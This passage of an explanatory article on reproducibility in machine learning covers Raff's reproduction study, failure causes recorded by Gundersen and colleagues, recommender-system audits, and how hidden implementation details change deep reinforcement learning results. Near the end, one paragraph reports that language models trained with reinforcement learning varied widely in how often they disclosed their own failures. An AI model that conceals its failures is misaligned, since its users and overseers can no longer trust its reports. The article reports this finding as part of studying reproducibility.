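Papers that specified their hyperparameters did far better in the simple test, but in the Cox model the hazard ratio for specifying them is 1.03, which is practically no effect. This is probably because the model compares papers that are alike in all their other recorded features, including readability. If Raff had to reread a paper three more times because the learning rate was missing, the delay can appear in the model as an effect of low readability rather than of the missing learning rate. So a ratio near 1 does not show that missing settings are harmless.

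Raff also fitted a version built from decision trees, which can handle nonlinear effects and interactions between variables. Given two papers, it correctly predicted which one he would finish first about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the linear model and 50% for guessing. Hyperparameters were again important in this version. His data therefore don't settle how much they matter, and later studies also conflict on this.

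In the tree-based model, longer papers also tended to take less time to reproduce, up to about 35 pages, which Raff again attributes to their having more room for implementation details. The model also showed that he tended to finish sooner when the authors had released code, even though he never read it. He suspects the reason was psychological, since he may have put in more effort when he was confident that the result was real. The effect of released code was not statistically significant in the linear model. If confidence did speed him up, it probably also explains some of the advantage of papers whose authors replied.

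### The causes Raff remembered

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, and he writes that this would have been valuable. In the 2019 paper he instead listed from memory the main reasons he had felt unable to reproduce a paper:

- The notation or language was unclear, so that he could not work out what a component did.
- The authors had left out a step of the algorithm completely.
- They gave a loss function or another formula but not its gradient, the derivative that tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model. He derived it himself, and his results did not match.
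- They had left out hyperparameters or some similar detail that seemed minor but made a big difference.

All four causes are gaps or ambiguities in the text, and Raff rarely suspected that a result was false or rested on a seriously flawed program. The list partly reflects what he had asked authors about, and it doesn't measure how common each cause was. For many papers he can't have been certain of the cause, because someone who never gets a method to work doesn't find out whether the problem was a missing learning rate, an unmentioned step or a bug in their own code. The gradient problem is also smaller now than it was for the older papers in his sample, because libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically.

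The larger limitation is that all the results come from one person's attempts. Raff reproduced none of the six Bayesian papers or the four on fairness. He thinks a specialist might have succeeded, so he regards his success rate as a lower bound and doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. He estimates that repeating the study with 125 people under the same conditions would take a thousand years of combined effort.

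The rate may also be too high. One NeurIPS reviewer named the biased sample as the study's main weakness. Raff picked papers that interested him, and many of the early ones described popular algorithms that other people had already reproduced many times. For those, he could consult lecture notes and similar material without opening anyone's code. Details missing from these papers were often available elsewhere, so some of his 162 successes drew on what others had written about the method as well as on the paper itself.

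## Which problems do reproducers record when they fail?

Raff didn't record why his attempts failed, but he hoped that others would record why theirs did. Gundersen and colleagues, whose success rates Coakley and colleagues used for their estimate, documented the problems they ran into and compared the papers they reproduced with those they didn't, in a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

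### Forty hours per paper

The team took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, by citation counts from January 2018. They dropped eight of the 30 because those papers needed new data or special hardware. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22 and didn't contact any authors, because they thought a paper's documentation should contain everything a reproducer needs. They therefore didn't have the help from authors that may have kept many of Raff's attempts from failing.

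The team used the authors' code where it had been released and otherwise wrote their own. They counted each method run on each dataset as one experiment and usually began with the first one in the paper whose materials were available. An experiment succeeded if it gave the same result as the paper or at least led to the same conclusion. A paper was a full success if every completed experiment succeeded, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If the team completed no experiment, they recorded "no result".

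| What the authors shared | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Paper and data | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. Suppose that sharing code makes no difference, and that the same 11 papers would have succeeded anyway. The probability that exactly k of them are among the seven papers with code is

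P(k) = C(11, k) · C(11, 7 − k) / C(22, 7)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Six or seven successes would come up 3.2% of the time. An equally lopsided result in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With one more failure among the seven, it would be 0.17. The 95% confidence intervals are also very wide: 42% to nearly 100% for papers with code, and 12% to 62% for those without.

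Code plausibly helps, and Salunkhe and colleagues saw a gap in the same direction with AI agents. But 86% and 33% are rough figures that depend on a generous definition of success. The team completed only one of the ten experiments in a paper counted as a full success. In a paper counted as a partial success, they completed about eight of 68 experiments, and only one of those matched. In an earlier version posted online, Gundersen and colleagues labelled five papers differently, and listed one as a failure although none of its completed experiments had failed. The overview table in the published version agrees with the totals above.

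The time limit also had a large effect. In 12 of the 22 attempts, the team recorded the full 40 hours with experiments still unfinished, including seven of the ten unsuccessful attempts without code. More time would not have been enough for some of these attempts, because the team also recorded 40 hours when an experiment needed more computing power than they had. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* reports similar limits in a recent audit of 133 results by AI agents. The most frequent obstacle, recorded for 68 results, was that a full reproduction would have taken more time or resources than the agents had.

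The team gave up on two papers with no result, one after 8 hours and the other after 22, because the text lacked the instructions they needed. These are the clearest cases of an omission stopping an attempt, though the team allows that the real obstacle may have been their own lack of expertise.

### Problems found only in failures

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 69 problems of 20 types. In the table below, "failures" includes attempts with no result. The failure counts come from rounded shares that the team published, and the weights come from a regression explained later.

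| Source | Problem | Cases | Cases in failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Covers the method but not the experiments | 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Code | Covers only part of the method | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Code | Poorly documented | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Code | Experimental setup not described, or different from the article | 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Code | Unclear which version the authors used | 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
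| Code | Compiled, so nobody can inspect it | 2 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Code | Random seeds or number generators not specified | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the method | 5 | 3 | −0.28 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 | −0.27 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 | −0.15 |
| Article | Several ways to do a sub-task, without the one used | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
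| Article | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Article | Hyperparameters or experiment parameters not shared | 6 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Article | Contains an error | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Data | Dataset online does not match the one specified | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Data | Unspecified subset of a dataset | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Data | Preprocessed data not shared | 4 | 3 | −0.06 |
| Data | Split into training, validation and test sets not described | 4 | 4 | −0.82 |
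| Results | Presented in a way that makes comparison hard | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Resources | No access to the necessary hardware or software | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |

Ambiguous descriptions were the most common problem, with 24 cases, but they did little to distinguish failures from successes. Fifteen cases were in failures and nine in successes. Half of the 22 papers failed, so we would expect about 12 cases in each group if ambiguity made no difference. Some ambiguities surely matter more than others, but the team did not record which details were unclear, so we can't tell which ones contributed to the failures.

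Data problems distinguished failed reproductions from successful ones much better. All five dataset mismatches and all four undescribed splits occurred in failed reproductions. The study may understate how often data problems stop a reproduction, because the team had dropped papers whose data they could not get.

By contrast, reproduction succeeded for four of the six papers with unshared hyperparameters and all four with unspecified seeds. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting the data is extremely important, while the quality of code documentation matters much less if the authors share the code.

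The results for code have a simpler explanation, though. A reproducer can only find faults in code that exists, and six of the seven papers with usable code were reproduced, so almost any fault in the code, such as a missing seed, will look harmless. Compiled code, the exception in the table, fits this explanation because the team counted papers with compiled code as having no code.

The team's way of recording problems may also miss some of them. Someone who can't find the right dataset may never notice that the learning rate is missing. Records of failed attempts could then include fewer problems from later stages, which would make missing hyperparameters look less harmful than they are.

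### Why the regression cannot rank the problems

To find out which problems mattered most, Gundersen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a list of yes-or-no facts about a paper into a probability of success:

s = 0.20 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Each x is 1 if the paper has that problem and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight in the table. A negative weight lowers the predicted chance of success. For a paper with no recorded problems, s is 0.20 and the probability is 55%. A dataset mismatch alone lowers it to 31%. Unspecified seeds alone raise it to 75%, probably because those papers came with code, so this is not a reason to hide seeds.

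The model's three largest weights are for dataset mismatch, unspecified seeds and undescribed splits. The model classified 20 of the 22 papers correctly, but it was fitted to those same papers because the team decided there were too few to set any aside for testing. It has 21 adjustable numbers (20 weights and the constant) to fit 22 outcomes, so it could do well on these papers even if most of the weights meant nothing, and only a test on new papers could show whether it had found a real pattern.

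An ordinary logistic regression has no best weight for a problem that occurs only in failures, because making the weight more negative always improves the fit a little. Dataset mismatches occurred only in failures but have a finite weight of −1.00, which suggests that the software penalized large weights, as many packages do by default. With such a penalty, a problem's weight depends partly on how often it occurred, so the ranking is partly a ranking by frequency. Unspecified subsets also occurred only in failures, but they occurred once, compared with five times for dataset mismatches, and their weight is −0.20.

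A direct count doesn't depend on the model, but it also has too few papers. If dataset mismatches had nothing to do with failure, all five would still fall in the same group, either failures or successes, about 3.5% of the time. The same probability for the four undescribed splits is 9%. Among 20 types of problem, one result at 3.5% is not surprising. The data problems are good candidates for further study, but this evidence can't establish that they matter more than the other problems.

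### What larger collections of reports add

*Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) covered far more cases because it used other people's reproductions. The researchers read 142 reports from ReScience C and tagged the problems the reproducers described. The journal publishes attempts to replicate earlier computations with independently written open-source software (*Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"*, 2023). It also carried reports from recent rounds of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, whose template has a place for reproducers to say what was easy and what was difficult.

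The reproducers succeeded in 81% of the 142 reports, partly succeeded in 9% and failed in 10%. The success rate may be high partly because people who give up early may never write a report. Failed reproductions lacked code 15.79% more often than successful ones, and hyperparameter details 19.91% more often. Fostiropoulos and colleagues therefore see missing experimental details, such as hyperparameters, as a potential cause of failure.

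Ten percent of 142 is only about 14 failures, too few to justify two decimal places. If the 19.91% means percentage points, each failed paper accounts for about seven points, so three papers could produce the whole gap. The direction of cause is also unclear, because reproducers whose numbers don't match have good reason to look for missing settings and complain about them, while those who succeed may not mention a value that was easy to guess.

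In information retrieval, the study of search and recommendation, Staudinger, Kern and colleagues (2024) analysed 45 reports on only 17 papers in *Mission Reproducibility*, so they could compare what different groups had found when reproducing the same paper. They sorted the problems into 13 categories. Fourteen of the 17 papers were reproducible to some degree without significant differences from the original results, but missing code, information or data often prevented the reproducers from repeating the whole experiment. Similarly, Gundersen and colleagues completed every experiment for only three of their 22 papers. An omission often blocks the reproduction of only one part of a paper.

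Reproducers of recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or books, set stricter conditions before they even started. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers on neural recommenders. They called a paper reproducible only if they could get two things:

- working code, or code that needed minimal changes;
- at least one of the original datasets, with the authors' split or enough information to recreate it.

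If a paper's materials weren't public, the researchers wrote to all its authors and waited 30 days. Only seven papers (39%) passed. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 26 papers, of which 12 (46%) passed. For three of those 12, the researchers could not reproduce the published numbers exactly.

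So 39% and 46% mainly measure how often authors share usable materials. The team did not rebuild the other methods from the text, because they expected that small unreported details of the implementation and evaluation could change the results. This was reasonable, but it means nobody tested whether a skilled person could have filled the gaps. Authors who shared the code for their core algorithm often left out the code for preprocessing, hyperparameter search, evaluation or the older methods used for comparison.

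Sharing was much better six years later. Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025), in *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, obtained materials for all ten papers they selected and could use those of nine. Yet according to their table, they reproduced only 24 of 65 results (37%), although they describe the share as slightly less than half in their summary. The model code generally matched the papers, but for five of the nine, the shared data split did not look like the random one the paper described. This supports the suspicion that data problems matter, and unlike the papers Gundersen and colleagues studied, nearly all of these had complete artifacts.

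### Do missing hyperparameters matter?

The studies seem to contradict each other on hyperparameters.

| Study | Could reproducers use the authors' code? | When hyperparameters counted as missing | Link to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | No | The main text gave neither the final values nor the search method and range | 38% success without them, 72% with them |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Yes, for 7 of 22 papers | The team ran into the gap | 2 of 6 cases were in failures |
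| Fostiropoulos and colleagues | Yes, where authors had released it | The report described the gap | Failures lacked them about 20% more often |

Much of the conflict disappears once we allow for sample size. Raff failed to reproduce 62% of the papers that specified no hyperparameters. Gundersen and colleagues failed with two of the six such papers they tried, or 33%, but the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 78%. Their result is compatible with Raff's, and also with no effect. They are right that their data show no link between sharing hyperparameters and success, but six cases are too few to rule one out.

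The studies also define missing details differently. Some of the settings that Raff counted as missing may have been in an appendix. The two later studies counted a gap only if it caused someone trouble, which leaves out settings that a reproducer guessed without noticing they were missing.

Whether the reproducer has the code probably matters more. A learning rate missing from the article may be in a configuration file. Raff worked without the code. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the settings for eight of their nine usable papers partly in the text and partly in the code. In the ReScience C reports, the settings for 71 of the 142 original studies were split the same way. According to Fostiropoulos and colleagues, reproducers who took the settings from the text were more likely to fail than those who took them from the code. That may be because the values in the text were incomplete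 or wrong, or because those papers had no usable code.

When neither the paper nor its code gives a setting, a reproducer can still search for a good value, and sometimes even that is unnecessary. *In-class Data Analysis Replications* (2023) describes students who tried to reproduce figures from a paper that used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, without stating its parameters or random seed. For one figure, 96.3% of the students still got a qualitatively similar result, and 3.7% matched it exactly. For another, 44.4% failed completely, possibly because the paper did not explain its measure of feature importance in detail, which the students also complained about. If so, a missing definition did more harm than missing settings, although random forests tend not to be very sensitive to their settings.

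For neural networks, the best evidence comes from the 2025 recommender study, in which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ignored the original settings and searched for their own, allowing each method up to 50 trials within 14 days on two datasets. On data about Amazon book purchases, a simple linear method had originally scored 113% higher than a neural method called LightGCN, but after the search the gap was only 11%. The data differed slightly between the two comparisons, but the team argues that the original tuning was a major reason for the larger gap. An outsider with enough computing time could probably find better settings than the published ones in this case.

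The search went badly for GTN, which takes much longer to train. With its authors' settings, GTN had come third on data from the review site Yelp. The team's search completed only 17 trials in the 14 days, or about 20 hours per trial, and GTN then performed very poorly, which the team attributes to the shortened search. The authors' settings mattered here because finding them again would have taken more time than the team had.

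These experiments took about six months of GPU time, which the team considers out of reach for many academics. Missing hyperparameters may therefore matter most when reproducers have no code and training takes a lot of computing. This explanation fits the evidence but is untested, because none of these studies varied either factor alone.

It could also explain why data problems looked worse than missing hyperparameters in the 22 attempts by Gundersen and colleagues. A hyperparameter search optimizes a score, so someone with the wrong dataset or split will find the settings that work best for that data rather than for the data used in the paper.

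## Why do small implementation choices matter so much in deep reinforcement learning?

Most of the systems described so far, like the leaf classifier, learn from a dataset that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes in an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over a whole attempt. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers have run large experiments in which they deliberately changed implementation details and measured the effects.

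### How a small difference grows

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, the training process itself influences which examples the agent learns from. A leaf classifier, by contrast, learns from the same photographs however badly it is doing.

Suppose two copies of a walking robot are identical except for a slight difference in learning rate. After the first update, one copy takes slightly longer steps and falls more often. Its next batch of data is full of falls, and it learns to stand still. The other copy stays upright long enough to learn that walking earns more reward. After a thousand updates, the two have trained on very different data.

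Small differences between runs can grow during training, which *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the cascading effect. The paper describes a test with about the smallest difference possible, a change in rounding that occurs when graphics cards add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. With every other source of chance held fixed, runs stayed close together early in training, but by the end their scores had a standard deviation of 12.41% of the average.

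A missing setting usually makes a much bigger difference than a rounding error, and it can affect training from the first step. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020) compares common rules for setting a network's starting values, the same kind of detail that differed between the Keras manual and the Keras code. In reinforcement learning, those values also determine which actions the agent tries first, and therefore what it sees. When the researchers trained an algorithm called TD3 to balance a pole on a cart, the agent never learned anything in some runs with one common rule, while another rule worked well.

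### The same algorithm with different scores

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much such choices change the results of well-known algorithms. They used simulated robots, mainly the one-legged Hopper and the more stable, two-legged HalfCheetah. They changed one setting at a time, kept the others at their defaults, and trained five agents per variant for two million steps. The score is the average total reward per attempt, and the ± figures are standard errors.

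The table shows the effect of replacing a small policy network, with two layers of 64 artificial neurons, with a larger one that has layers of 400 and 300. PPO and TRPO are training algorithms designed to limit how far each update changes the policy. DDPG stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

| Algorithm and task | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,790 ± 62 | 61 ± 33 |
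| PPO, HalfCheetah | 2,201 ± 323 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| TRPO, Hopper | 2,828 ± 70 | 2,909 ± 87 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4,198 ± 606 | 5,579 ± 354 |

On HalfCheetah, the large network ruined PPO's performance but seemed to help DDPG. Both network sizes were common in published work, so someone guessing a missing size could easily have picked the wrong one. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network, and they suggest a different learning rate or a tighter limit on updates might compensate. If so, someone with the right network size but the wrong learning rate could still fail to reproduce the result.

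The activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, mattered too. TRPO scored 205 on HalfCheetah when its policy network used tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, and 1,045 when it used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The same switch barely changed its score on Hopper. DDPG was sensitive to reward scaling, which means multiplying every reward by a constant before training. It failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01.

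The team then compared different programs for the same algorithm, all with the small network.

| Algorithm and program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

The Baselines version of TRPO scored highest of the three on Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah, so a reproducer could not have known in advance which program to pick. The TRPO comparison doesn't isolate differences in the code, though. According to the supplement, the rllab version predicted future rewards with a simple linear formula where the others used a neural network, and in at least one of the comparisons two of the programs trained on larger batches than the third. The DDPG comparison isolates the code better,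 because the team kept all the hyperparameters the same. With five runs each, chance also contributes to these gaps, and the team showed separately that random seeds alone can produce large gaps.

These choices also affect published comparisons between algorithms. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) collected the scores that different papers reported for TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The papers had used these algorithms as baselines, the older methods that a new one has to beat, but each had used different hyperparameters. For DDPG on HalfCheetah, two papers gave peak average scores of 7,490 and 6,614. Islam and colleagues trained for more episodes than either and never got above 4,461. They also had trouble matching earlier DDPG results on Hopper, even with the reported settings.

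Two earlier papers had recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1 for DDPG, but the team got much higher scores on HalfCheetah when they left the rewards unscaled. Later work, discussed below, casts doubt on that correction too.

### What the description of PPO left out

These comparisons show that code matters, but they don't identify which lines are responsible. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for those lines in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which its developers had presented as an improvement on TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization).

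Both algorithms alternate between collecting experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy to favour actions that turned out well. The advantage A measures how much better an action was than the policy's average action in that situation. The new policy may give the action a different probability from the old one, and the ratio of the two is

ρ = (probability under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

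Raising the average of ρ · A makes good actions more likely. But the experience came from the old policy, so it is a poor guide to what a very different policy would do. TRPO therefore maximizes

average of ρ · A, subject to D(old, new) ≤ δ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This constraint takes a lot of computation. PPO replaces it with a simpler rule and maximizes

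average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. The formula rewards raising that to 12%, and gives nothing for going further.

Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's better scores. When Engstrom and colleagues read the standard program, however, they found nine other choices that the PPO paper described barely or not at all:

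- The program divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, and cuts off extreme rewards.
- It rescales observations to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and cuts off extreme observations.
- It uses a particular rule for the networks' starting values, with a scale that differs between layers, and tanh between the layers.
- It lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks, limits the size of each update's gradient, and applies clipping to a second network, the value network, which predicts future reward.

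The team was able to test every combination of only four of these choices: reward scaling, starting values, the falling learning rate and value clipping. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of PPO. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version and trained five agents at the best rate. The first three choices each had a large effect, and the highest scores required them.

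A second experiment separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra choices. The team trained PPO and TRPO with and without these choices, tuned each version, and used at least 80 agents for every score. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot, and Humanoid is a more complex, human-shaped one.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
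| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between plain TRPO and PPO with extras. We can estimate how much of the performance gap the extras explain by either adding them to TRPO or removing them from PPO. Adding them to TRPO closes 52% of the gap on Walker2d, 90% on Hopper and 202% on Humanoid, where the upgraded TRPO overtakes PPO. Removing them from PPO closes 111%, 79% and 60% of the gap on the same tasks. No single percentage is right, because the extras help the two algorithms by different amounts. But all six figures are above 50%, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the extras account for most of PPO's advantage. Their further claim, that the choice of algorithm makes no significant difference once the extras are the same, is too strong. On Humanoid, TRPO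 with extras beat PPO with extras by 224 points, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of extras. This version outscored PPO with clipping but no extras on all three tasks, so the extras, which were missing from the description, improved scores at least as much as the clipping PPO is known for.

Someone who implemented only the PPO formula and tuned it well would have ended up with something like "PPO without extras", which reached 83% to 85% of the full version's score on all three tasks. By many definitions that is a failed reproduction, but the agent works. Sometimes omitting details hurts performance more. Rao and colleagues started from a bare version of PPO, and on some of their six tasks it learned nothing until they added both a falling learning rate and a rescaling of the advantages.

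### Which of fifty choices mattered

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested far more choices, over 50 in all. They built one program in which they could vary each choice, and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. The study covers on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from experience that the current policy has just collected.

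When the team set everything at random, the agents learned little or nothing. We would expect this if some values of each setting prevent learning altogether. If each of 50 independent choices had a 10% chance of landing on such a value, only 0.5% of random combinations would avoid them all. So a reproducer who lacks one setting has a much better chance of success than one who lacks dozens.

The team therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design or normalization. In each experiment they randomized one group and the learning rate, and kept everything else at values known to work. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group. This measure suits the question of missing details well, because someone reproducing a paper on a modest budget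 would do much the same.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starting weights in the policy's last layer | Smaller weights alone raised the Humanoid score by 66% |
| Rescaling observations | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Rescaling the value network's targets | Crucial on two tasks, a slight help on two, harmful on Walker2d |
| Learning rate, and how much later rewards count | Very strong |
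| Lowering the learning rate during training | Small gains, except 15% on one task |
| Limiting the gradient | Small gain, and the exact limit hardly mattered |
| Which of two standard optimizers | Small differences |
| Clipping the value network | Lowered scores at every setting tried |

A detail missing from a paper is sometimes just an arbitrary choice that its authors never tested. The original PPO program applied clipping to the value network, which the paper did not mention, but a reproducer who left it out would have done slightly better. The program also calculates advantages once and then passes over the data several times. The paper leaves this out too, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that recalculating the advantages before each pass worked better.

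Andrychowicz and colleagues also got different results from earlier studies. They ranked tanh first among activation functions and ReLU last, whereas Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with ReLU or a variant of it, possibly because Henderson's team left the other settings at their defaults while the later team varied them too. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that changing one choice alone can give misleading results when it interacts with others, as the learning rate does with the batch size.

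### Eight months on one paper

In all these experiments the researchers knew which choice they had changed, but someone reproducing a paper sees only that training has failed. Matthew Rahtz (2018) described this experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He was reproducing a method from OpenAI and DeepMind in which people compare short video clips of an agent, a second network called the reward predictor learns their preferences, and the agent trains on that network's predictions.

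Rahtz planned about three months for a side project, which he thought was pessimistic, and it took about eight. Other commitments caused some of the delay, but getting the method to work in even a simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

The longest delay came from one forgotten normalization step. Observations went into two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward predictor, and he had normalized them only in the first. He looked for the cause for a couple of months, but the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine and gave no sign of the problem. He eventually noticed that training improved much more than it should have when he fed in the difference between video frames. Taking the difference had removed the constant background, which led him to the missing normalization.

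This was his own mistake, and he doesn't blame the paper for leaving the step out. His account still shows the effect an omission of that size would have, since someone who had never read about the step would have been in the same position.

Each guess also took time and money to check. Training an agent to play Pong took him up to ten hours. At ten hours each, running the 125 combinations of three missing hyperparameters in the leaf example one after another would take 52 days. Near the end, he reran a setup he thought was finished, and it succeeded in only one of three attempts, so a failed run didn't prove that a guess was wrong. In total, he spent about $850 on computing.

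We can't infer from one person's side project how long such work usually takes. But *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes a similar problem with another landmark method. It notes that authors can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution in such a complex system.

### Do current libraries still differ?

All of these studies date from 2020 or earlier, and researchers now usually use a library's implementation of PPO rather than write their own. If these implementations matched, much of the problem would be gone.

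Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared implementations of PPO from five well-known libraries. They gave all five the same hyperparameters, close to those in the PPO paper, and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games. Agents beat a professional human tester in half of the runs with three of the libraries, but in less than 15% with the other two, RLlib and Tianshou.

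Tianshou's developers traced their library's low scores to a misleading code example in its public files, which suggests that the documentation was at fault, not the algorithm. Nobody has explained RLlib's scores, and the team can't rule out that it misconfigured the library. Even so, the team members were experienced researchers who followed the libraries' own examples and contacted the developers.

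The three stronger libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine individual games. The team searched the libraries' code and found three inconsistencies. Two concerned how the programs handle gradients, and turning those steps off made no difference. The third was the maximum length of a game. Two libraries stopped each game after 108,000 frames, while OpenAI Baselines let it run longer because of a default in other software it relied on. Comparing the three sets of PPO hyperparameters would not have revealed this discrepancy. Once the team set the same limit everywhere, three of the nine differences disappeared. On the game Atlantis, the Baselines score fell from about 2.1 million to 0.85 million, in line with the other two.

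Six differences remained. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, we would expect about three significant results by chance, so some of the six may not be real. But the one on ChopperCommand is far too large to be luck, because two libraries averaged over 5,500 points and the third about 900. After the team reported its results, developers found two more inconsistencies that could explain the rest.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated three of Islam's DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with a newer library. The largest batch size again performed best, but the largest network no longer beat a medium one, and unscaled rewards no longer beat scaled ones. Both sets of results may be correct for the implementation that produced them.

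Even the same program with the same hyperparameters can train differently. In IMPALA, a method that gathers experience on many processors in parallel, the speed of the machine affects how soon each processor receives the updated policy. *Cleanba* (2023) describes an experiment that deliberately slowed this step. The learning curves changed noticeably across ten seeds, although the hyperparameters were identical. Authors would probably not think to report such a delay, because it isn't a setting they chose.

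Newer studies also find that hyperparameters can strongly affect results. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, changed one of PPO's default settings at a time and trained 20 agents for each variant. Final scores differed drastically, though two variants were still improving when training ended, so part of the gap may reflect how fast they learn. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that a few hyperparameters usually cause most of the variation, but that they are not the same ones everywhere. For one algorithm, the learning rate mattered most on average, but another setting mattered more in five environments. Someone reproducing a paper who tunes only the hyperparameters that usually matter can therefore miss the one that matters most in their case.

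Many changes still have little or no effect. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) tests variants of SAC, a widely used successor to algorithms like DDPG. One change to the quantity that guides the policy had almost no effect, but letting some variants store and reuse old experience greatly increased the share of random configurations that worked.

Small numerical differences can also matter when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compares six ways of running the same training that differ in details such as floating-point rounding. The models solved between 33% and 46% of the problems, but the rate at which they disclosed their failures ranged from 19% to 85%. Someone who checked only the share of problems solved could believe they had reproduced the original model when theirs behaves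 very differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that training can become unstable when one program generates the model's answers and another updates it, because the two calculate slightly different probabilities.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now teaches that, for PPO, "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

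### Changing the detail on purpose

Surveys of reproductions can't establish that a missing detail caused a failure. For instance, Raff's higher success rate with papers that listed their hyperparameters may partly reflect more careful authors. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people train the same robots with the same program, with reward scaling on or off. With enough runs to average out chance, the difference in score must come from reward scaling. Hundal and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the frame limit, and changing it closed the gap on Atlantis.

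An experiment that changes one implementation detail shows the effect of that detail only under the other settings used. For example, a large network ruined PPO with the default learning rate, but might not have done so with a different one. Results about tanh or reward scaling can therefore reverse from one study to the next without either team having made a mistake, and a list of "details that matter" from one program is an unreliable guide to another.

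These researchers also had the code, which reproducers lack, so they could list the choices before testing them. Someone with only the PPO paper could have tried 20 learning rates in an afternoon, but would have had to suspect that the program rescaled its rewards before thinking to test that choice.

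## Do unreported random seeds block reproduction?

A missing random seed could stop other people from getting a method to work. It could also leave them unable to tell that they have succeeded, because they don't know how far a correct run's score can be from the published one. The evidence mainly supports the second possibility.

### Getting a method to work without the seed

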